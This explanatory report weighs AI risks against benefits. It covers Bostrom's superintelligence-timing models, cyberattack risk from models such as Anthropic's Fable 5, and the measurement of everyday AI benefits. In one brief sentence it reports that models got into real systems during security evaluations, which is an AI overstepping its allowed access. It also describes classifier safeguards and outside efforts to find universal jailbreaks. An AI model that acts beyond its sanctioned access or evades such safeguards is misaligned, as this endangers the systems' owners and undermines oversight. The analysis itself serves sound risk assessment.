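Discounting favours waiting because most of the extra life is centuries away. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can favour launching sooner, since impatient people want the better life to begin. The prospect of a better life also favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a society facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should still wait about 3.6 years, because waiting improves its chance of reaching that life.

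Risk aversion here means that an extra ten years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. But he uses a mild degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. It implies that a person should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death, only slightly below the coin flip's 50%, to double the discounted value of their remaining life.

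Even with this adjustment, the model's recommended launch date carries a high risk. In the 50% example, the launch comes after 8.4 years, with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, a rate chosen to produce an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about 0.8%, since 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 17 years instead of 9.4, and a risk at launch of 8% instead of 19%. This overstatement doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on how many years people have left in total.

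### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may also speed up once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Researchers could then test the real system, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years (less than four months), then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. The remaining risk falls by 30% in those first 0.3 years, compared with a 23% fall over the five years before AGI.

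If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and then launch. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Skipping the five years before AGI would raise the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but in the model, saving people who would die in the meantime outweighs the added risk. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards AGI and then slowing down before deploying it widely.

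This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, and the numbers for it are assumptions. It also requires that someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he says any lead today is a few months, which is shorter than the optimal pause in his model.

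Testing can make a pause more useful. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it is first built, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. In the same scenario with AGI five years away, the best fixed pause is 1.3 years and leaves an average risk of 20.2%. A developer who launches early when the tests go well and waits when they go badly would pause for 3.2 years on average and reduce the average risk to 17.3%. Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

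He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts national security, AI development may move into the military, with less public oversight. If computer hardware keeps improving in the meantime, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. An international ban could prevent development from moving abroad, but enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

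All of these are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are or compare them with the dangers of not pausing. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Whether people would live for centuries

The paper largely assumes that a superintelligence on our side could stop ageing. It gives no probability for this, and it assumes the medicine would arrive as soon as the AI does. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

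Doubt about life extension changes the first model less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch brings 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people live another 40 years. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the largest acceptable risk is 77%. If the chance of such long lives is only 1%, the largest acceptable risk is still 25%. The possible gain is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs nearly everything else, which supports Bostrom's argument but is also a reason to be wary of the method.

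Some outcomes could also be worse than death. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the commenter cousin_it argued that a few powerful people might align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The paper's model leaves out such servitude, which very long lives would make much worse. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 ordinary years are good, a 3% chance of that misery would cancel out 42 years of life expectancy, more than the average person has left.

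Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die during a delay. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and face a lower risk of death over that whole period than they would in ten years at current rates. One critic complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it has been slow so far.

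Long life from superintelligence is very different from the concrete benefits in the missing-benefits argument. Superintelligence has not yet given anyone an extra year of life, and the deaths caused by delay would look like any other deaths from cancer or old age. Voters could therefore overlook this benefit completely, even if Bostrom were right about its size.

### Whether only existing people count

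Bostrom's models adopt a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, not because it prevents all later generations from being born.

Bostrom's earlier work is famous for the opposite emphasis. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that once future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could have a billion good years ahead. Raising the chance of reaching them by one percentage point is worth 10 million years, so it would justify almost any delay anyone has proposed. A later paper of his, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, values a reduction in extinction risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives.

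The choice between these views affects the best launch date more than most other assumptions do. The table below uses the example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first three rows come from Bostrom's formula. The last row applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, with an invented 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction.

| Whose interests count | Yearly risk while waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
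|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 10% | 4 months | 48% |
| Someone with 40 years left | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Someone with 60 years left | 1.7% | 12.7 years | 13% |
| All future generations | 0.1% | 38 years | 1% |

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the discussion that the choice of ethical view therefore determines the answer in advance, and that the rest is "fancy dress-up work". He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. By the figures above, a generation that cared only about itself, and thought it had a 1% chance of living 1,400 years, should have accepted a 25% risk of extinction, even though extinction would have prevented all later generations from existing.

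Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is worth exploring because it may be part of a more complicated correct view, though he doesn't claim that it is correct itself. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He suggested that most politicians would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive could still live happily to old age.

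Another commenter cited some evidence for Bostrom's side, a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about extinction in the most straightforward way did not judge it uniquely bad. But people could care enough about the future to reject a 20% risk. The last row of the table gives future generations full weight, and someone who gave them only a little weight would still want a longer delay than the person-affecting model recommends.

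Existing people also want things besides more years of good life. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that they want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that love for children favours a later launch but love for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he suggests in his paper that the two may roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this reasoning covers only people who are alive now. The models leave out a person's wish for humanity to continue after their death. Bostrom told Kulveit that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not done.

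### Whether years can be added up across people

In Bostrom's models, as in Jones's method, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A critic on LessWrong used this equivalence to construct a case in which 97% of humanity is killed and the other 3% each live another 1,400 years. Under the first model this is an improvement, because average remaining life rises from 40 years to 42.

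Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the years are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable, which is why he then builds more complicated models. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same.

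This is a fair answer about the first model, and people who quote the 97% figure as Bostrom's advice are misrepresenting him. But the critic's objection also applies to his later models, in which the best choice is often to launch at a risk of around 20%. Almost nobody would agree to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live longer, and anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 20% chance of extinction is even worse, because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild.

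Some of Bostrom's own wording is also easy to misunderstand. In the version of the paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible".

### Whether anyone needs to consent

Unlike a patient offered surgery, nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000.

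That is a guess, and the answer might depend heavily on who was asked. Bostrom says people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. In the table above, the person with 10 years left should want to launch within months, and the person with 60 years left should want to wait more than 12 years. No single date suits them both, and a majority vote would impose one group's gamble on the other.

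Kulveit made the related objection that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that the best timing can be studied without settling who should choose it. He also expects that the actual decision probably won't come from a fully legitimate process. If so, the people making it may have no right to accept a 20% risk on everyone else's behalf, even if the calculation is correct.

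## Weighing cyberattacks against useful AI

Cyberattacks are easier to weigh against AI's benefits than extinction is, because they happen every day. Companies can count some of their losses, insure against them and repair the damage, and a government that allows too much risk this year can change the rules next year. Estimates of the total losses are still rough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But this tenfold range is narrow compared with the estimates of doom that Growiec and Prettner collected, which differ by a factor of more than 9,000.

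The harm and the benefit come from the same skill. An AI that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief break in or help the bank fix the flaw first. Releasing it may therefore cause some breaches and prevent others.

Some cyberattacks do permanent harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and an attack that shut down a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

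### What a new model adds

Only a new model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do, counts against releasing it. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm as

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The marginal risk is this figure with the model minus the figure without it. A model can add risk even if attackers learn nothing new from it. If it carries out familiar attacks cheaply against thousands of companies, it multiplies the number of attempts. A developer will miss this added risk if it asks only whether its model can do something criminals can't.

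*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI changes the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it compares the expected yearly damage when attackers make little or no use of AI with the expected damage when they use the AI available at the time. AI increased the expected damage for seven of the nine, sometimes by producing more attacks and sometimes by making each one more likely to succeed or more damaging. The estimates are educated guesses. Nine human experts assessed one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

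### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to break into a country's companies. If 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. A developer with a new model that is good at finding software flaws has four choices.

| Choice (invented figures) | Attempts | Share that succeed | Expected loss ($ billion) | Other benefits ($ billion) | Net gain over no release ($ billion) |
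|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100,000 | 2.0% | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Selected defenders only | 100,000 | 1.8% | 9.00 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| Everyone, with safeguards | 105,000 | 1.8% | 9.45 | 2.8 | 3.35 |
| Everyone, without safeguards | 120,000 | 2.2% | 13.20 | 3.0 | −0.20 |

The share of cyberattacks that succeed depends on how both attackers and defenders use the model. The model is also valuable to the developer and its customers for other uses, such as writing software. Safeguards reduce this value slightly because they sometimes block harmless requests.

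Releasing the model to everyone with safeguards does the most good overall, although releasing it only to selected defenders leads to the smallest losses from crime. If enough attackers got round the safeguards to raise the success rate of attempts above about 2.2%, the developer should have kept the model for defenders. This decision allows for some trial and error, unlike the decision to launch a superintelligence. A developer who saw losses rising after a month could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

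If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, losses are $13.2 billion whatever this developer does. The marginal risk of its own model is close to zero, and safeguards would only make the model less useful. But if both developers skipped safeguards for this reason, the country would lose $3.75 billion more a year than if both had used them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that measuring marginal risk only against earlier AI may gradually lead developers to treat intolerable risks as normal. If each of ten successive models increased losses by 5% over the one before, no single increase would look alarming, yet losses would end up 63% higher. Comparing each model with a world without AI would show the whole increase. Both comparisons are useful, because the first measures what one more release would change and the second shows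 whether the total has become too high.

### Anthropic's two releases

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It instead gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

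The restriction made it harder for attackers to get the model and gave the partners a head start. But Anthropic gave up most of the revenue it could have earned, and everyone else went without the model's help, including thousands of smaller organisations with their own systems to defend.

On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Fable 5 came with new safeguards, including separate AI systems, called classifiers, that detect requests about hacking and most requests about biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It offered its Glasswing partners the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards,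 under the name Claude Mythos 5.

The general release made the model useful to far more people. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But because of the safeguards, biologists and security workers without special access get a weaker model for much of their work, and business customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

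If more than 95% of sessions lose nothing, though, the safeguards do little to reduce the model's usefulness, and the decision to release it depends mainly on whether they work. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get past the safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

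A company has reasons to exaggerate the power of a model it sells. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well AI can exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence range of three to 13 months. If that trend continued, other leading models would reach the same level around November. The restriction could therefore provide a little time to fix software.

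Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, its low rate of false alarms was an advantage, because people have to check each reported flaw before fixing it.

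### What attackers did next

For several months, defenders seemed to be winning. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the project behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But he also warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

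On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said the attackers weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the formula, the largest change seems to have been in the number of attempts.

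Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is a rise from about 10 a day to 52. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so the number of reports may have risen faster than the number of attacks. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

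On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Its announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order by President Trump. The FBI didn't name any victims or culprits, or announce any arrests, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

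The three accounts are strong evidence that AI is now adding to cybercrime, but they don't show that releasing Fable 5 was a mistake. The NCSC mostly points to causes other than Fable 5, although the resold access could include Anthropic's models. It's also impossible to say how many more breaches there would have been if Glasswing's partners hadn't fixed their software first.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

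Optimists can point to earlier tools that automated hacking. These caused similar alarm when they spread widely in the 2000s, but they became standard equipment for defenders as well as attackers. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that AI will follow the same path after a dangerous period in which some organisations can't respond in time. Defenders also have an advantage because a software maker can fix a flaw once and protect every customer who installs the update.

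But many customers don't install updates promptly. According to NCSC guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, finding more flaws could even make an organisation less secure if it has no process for deciding which to fix and then fixing them.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that AI favours attackers for now because their work is easier to automate. When an attacker's AI attempts a break-in, the result is clear at once, and it can try again if it fails. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a mistaken fix can shut down the systems it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to check each important step, which slows defenders down. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports about threats.

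The events of 2026 support Chismon in the short run, but they also suggest that "defenders" is too broad a category. Large software makers with expert staff used AI to fix previously unknown flaws. Attackers used it to find familiar weaknesses that ordinary organisations had neglected, which better software from the large companies does little to fix. AI can therefore help both large software makers and attackers while ordinary organisations become less safe.

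Even if AI helped defenders more than attackers overall, the public might not notice, because prevented breaches don't make the news. Public fear of AI hacking could therefore grow even as the danger shrank.

### Who pays

In the example, releasing the model without safeguards gives the developer and its customers $3 billion in benefits and costs crime victims an extra $3.2 billion. Safeguards would save the victims $3.75 billion but cost the developer and its customers $200 million, so a developer that cared only about sales would leave the safeguards out. Victims can buy insurance, but they pay the premiums themselves, and insurance doesn't make the developer more careful.

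Making developers pay for the damage would give them a reason to use safeguards. Gans's argument for liability can't work for extinction, but it could work here because the victims would be alive to sue. It is hard, though, to prove which model an attacker used and whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Responsibility is clearer when a developer's own tests go wrong. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations.

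Developers also aren't the only ones to blame. The NCSC says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and if ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, the companies that skipped them share responsibility. Much of the harm falls on customers whose data leaks, though they had no say in the AI or the security. In Japan, 588 of the 830 October breaches affected fewer than 100,000 people each. A law that covers only disasters would miss most of this harm. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, counts property damage only when a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it.

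Anthropic's $100 million in free use shows that a developer can pay for some defence voluntarily. But if AI increased worldwide cybercrime by 1%, the increase would cost about $5 billion a year.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Defenders also benefit from these open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

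But anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can leave out classifiers like Fable 5's and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses to help with crime. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. Seger and colleagues (2023) warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers can't withdraw a model once it is open. In the invented example, an open release is roughly the option without safeguards, except that the developer can't change course after a bad first month.

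Marginal risk still matters for open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that Seger and colleagues had offered no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks. The NCSC has since reported that attackers use open models, but it has not reported how many attacks would have happened without them.

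*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each new open model with existing tools and closed models. That comparison can go out of date if users later retrain the model or connect it to better tools. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a closed model is a poor baseline for an open one, because the closed model's developer can still withdraw it. An open model that only matches Fable 5 could still add a lot of risk, because attackers would get the same abilities without the safeguards. Waiting a few months to publish the open model would reduce that risk only if organisations used the time to fix their systems.

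## Everyday benefits of AI and why many go unnoticed

If people see few concrete benefits from AI, either they overlook the benefits they get or most of them haven't received many yet. Measurements so far suggest that chatbots benefit a minority of their users a lot and the rest only a little. People are least likely to notice the benefits of AI that professionals use on the public's behalf, as in weather forecasting and medicine.

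A benefit is concrete if the person has it now, notices it and can trace it to AI. Suppose a man has put off a confusing disability payments form for a month, then asks a chatbot to explain it and finishes it in 20 minutes. He is relieved, and he knows the chatbot helped because he typed the question himself. Few of AI's other benefits meet all three conditions so easily.

### Time saved at work

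The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many extra hours people who had used AI at work in the past week thought they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one hour, 31% said one to two, and 30% said three or more. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. These answers are all guesses, since nobody did the same week's work both with and without AI.

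Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* uses survey answers to estimate the time AI saves as a share of all hours worked, counting people who don't use AI as saving nothing. The share rose from 1.4% at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 53 minutes, or just over ten minutes a day. A gain that small is easy to miss, especially if it comes a minute at a time. But according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, only 39% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, so the average user saved a little over two hours a week.

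The time AI saves varies widely, even among users. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed about 20,000 American workers and found that 55% don't use AI regularly for their jobs. A third save at least an hour a week, and the 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. About 59% of workers with a graduate degree save at least an hour, compared with 20% of those who finished only high school. The survey recruited people online rather than by random sampling, so it may have included too many AI users, in which case the gains are even more concentrated.

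Using AI for a task doesn't always save time. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, workers report saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI does part of the work and 53% of those where it does most or all of it.

Scientists report unusually large gains from AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Most of the researchers behind the study work for Google, which sells AI. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. If the seven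 hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it gains about five.

The scientists already benefit from the time AI saves them, and they know AI is the source. The public has to wait for a new drug or material, and that wait may not get much shorter, because hypotheses have to be tested before they can help patients. Scientists put most of the saved time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments.

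### Where the saved time goes

Workers who finish a task early usually move on to another one. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even daily users earned no more. But an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at only 3%, so there was little saving to pass on to workers as pay. The 2% limit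 means workers didn't receive all of that saving, but they could have received half of it. The records also stop in December 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

In the United States, some employers seem to be filling the time AI saves with more work. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that most people who use AI frequently also see no change in mental effort, although they spend less time searching and writing. Workers whose jobs stay just as long and tiring won't feel that AI has benefited them, even if they get more done.

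If employers were keeping most of the gains, though, those gains should appear in profits. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people, 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the 80% who said AI had improved their own productivity. Companies that were already profiting from AI may have gained more without changing the 37% share, but only about 6% of respondents both credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its impact significant.

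Executives' estimates of productivity gains are lower still. Central banks and a university surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. The average estimated gain was 0.29%, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), far below the roughly 2% of working hours that Americans said they were saving at around the same time. Workers may be overestimating the time they save, and they may also be using it to do better work that nobody pays extra for. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) cites research by Coyle and Poquiz on how official statistics can miss such improvements.

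The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times what they had seen so far, but even an accurate forecast is not yet a concrete benefit.

### What people would want for giving AI up

Many people use chatbots outside work for free. Economists measure the benefit to these users as consumer surplus, the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For most products, economists can estimate this from how many people still buy as the price rises. Free products have no price, so researchers ask how much people would have to be paid to go without them.

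In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Someone who values the tools at $80 a month should refuse $50 and accept $100. From the answers, the researchers estimated a curve showing the share of users who would refuse each amount. The area under that curve, up to $500, gave an average value of $124.50 a month, or a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year across 115 million users.

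| Date of survey | Average value per user per month | Users (millions) | Consumer surplus ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | 99 | 116 |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 | 172 |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, the research team's running update. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth since then came from new users.

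Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out most of these benefits because it counts goods and services at the price people pay, which for a free chatbot is zero. If someone uses one instead of paying an adviser $60, GDP can fall, at least until they spend the $60 on something else. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate of the consumer surplus, for 2024, was $97 billion, while four leading companies took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States (both figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

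However, the total is a poor guide to how much the typical user benefits. In March 2026, half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the consumer surplus would be roughly $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. About 12% of people refused even $500, and they contribute around $60 of the $124.50 average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI brings substantial gains to "a broad share of the population", but $11 a month seems too little to support that.

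The total could be too high or too low. It may be too high because refusing an imaginary $500 is easy, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But capping each person's value at $500 pushes the estimate down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that people may not think of the AI inside search engines and customer-service systems when they answer, which would lower it further.

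### Storm warnings and cancer scans

Better hurricane forecasts can save lives, but hardly anyone could trace that benefit to AI. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model placed storms about 140 kilometres closer to their true positions than those from a leading conventional model. A family that gets out in time hears the warning from a television presenter or a phone alert, and the forecasters behind it compare many models, only some of which use AI. Nobody can say whether the family would have left without the AI. A town that avoids a needless evacuation because the forecast was more precise may not notice that it benefited.

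The benefits of AI in breast screening also often go unnoticed, though there is better evidence that they reach patients. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram in half of the cases, which is the usual practice. In the other half, AI picked out the riskiest scans for two radiologists to read, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

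Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have harmed them. The number of cancers found between screenings is more telling, because the last screening often missed them. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it is good evidence that AI saved doctors a lot of work without making screening worse. The trial hasn't shown that fewer women die when AI is used.

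Doctors can trace the benefit of AI across thousands of patients, but even a woman who knows that AI helped read her scan can't tell whether it made a difference in her case. If AI finds 29% more cancers, then for a little over a fifth of the women diagnosed, ordinary screening would not have led to a diagnosis. None of them can know whether she is in that group.

| Benefit | Has it now? | Notices it? | Traces it to AI? |
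|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's help with a form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time saved at work | Yes, unless the employer fills it | Sometimes | Usually |
| Scientists' saved time, for the public | Mostly not yet | No | No |
| Faster help from a call centre | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| More accurate hurricane warning | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Cancer found earlier | Yes | Yes | Not in her own case |

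### Whether there is much to notice yet

People may see few benefits from AI simply because most have received few. Two-thirds of American workers either don't use AI regularly at work or save less than an hour a week with it. Half of chatbot users would go without the tools for a month in exchange for the price of a modest lunch. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use at work as widespread but shallow: at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

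People who use AI seem to notice its benefits. Among workers who use it at least monthly, 51% told Lazer and colleagues that AI was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. This isn't proof, because people take up AI where they expect it to help, and many of the others have jobs where it can do little. The value users put on AI has also risen as the tools have improved. In a small survey in December 2024, half of users would have given it up for a month for 52 cents.

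Hidden benefits are harder to add up, because nobody has measured better forecasts and earlier diagnoses in the same units as chatbots. They can matter far more than an hour saved on email to the people they reach, but they may not reach many people in a given year. In the Swedish trial, AI found roughly one or two extra cancers for every 1,000 women screened. Even if every woman with one of those extra cancers had credited AI with saving her life, a national opinion poll would barely have moved. To change many minds, news of the benefit would have to persuade people who hadn't received it.

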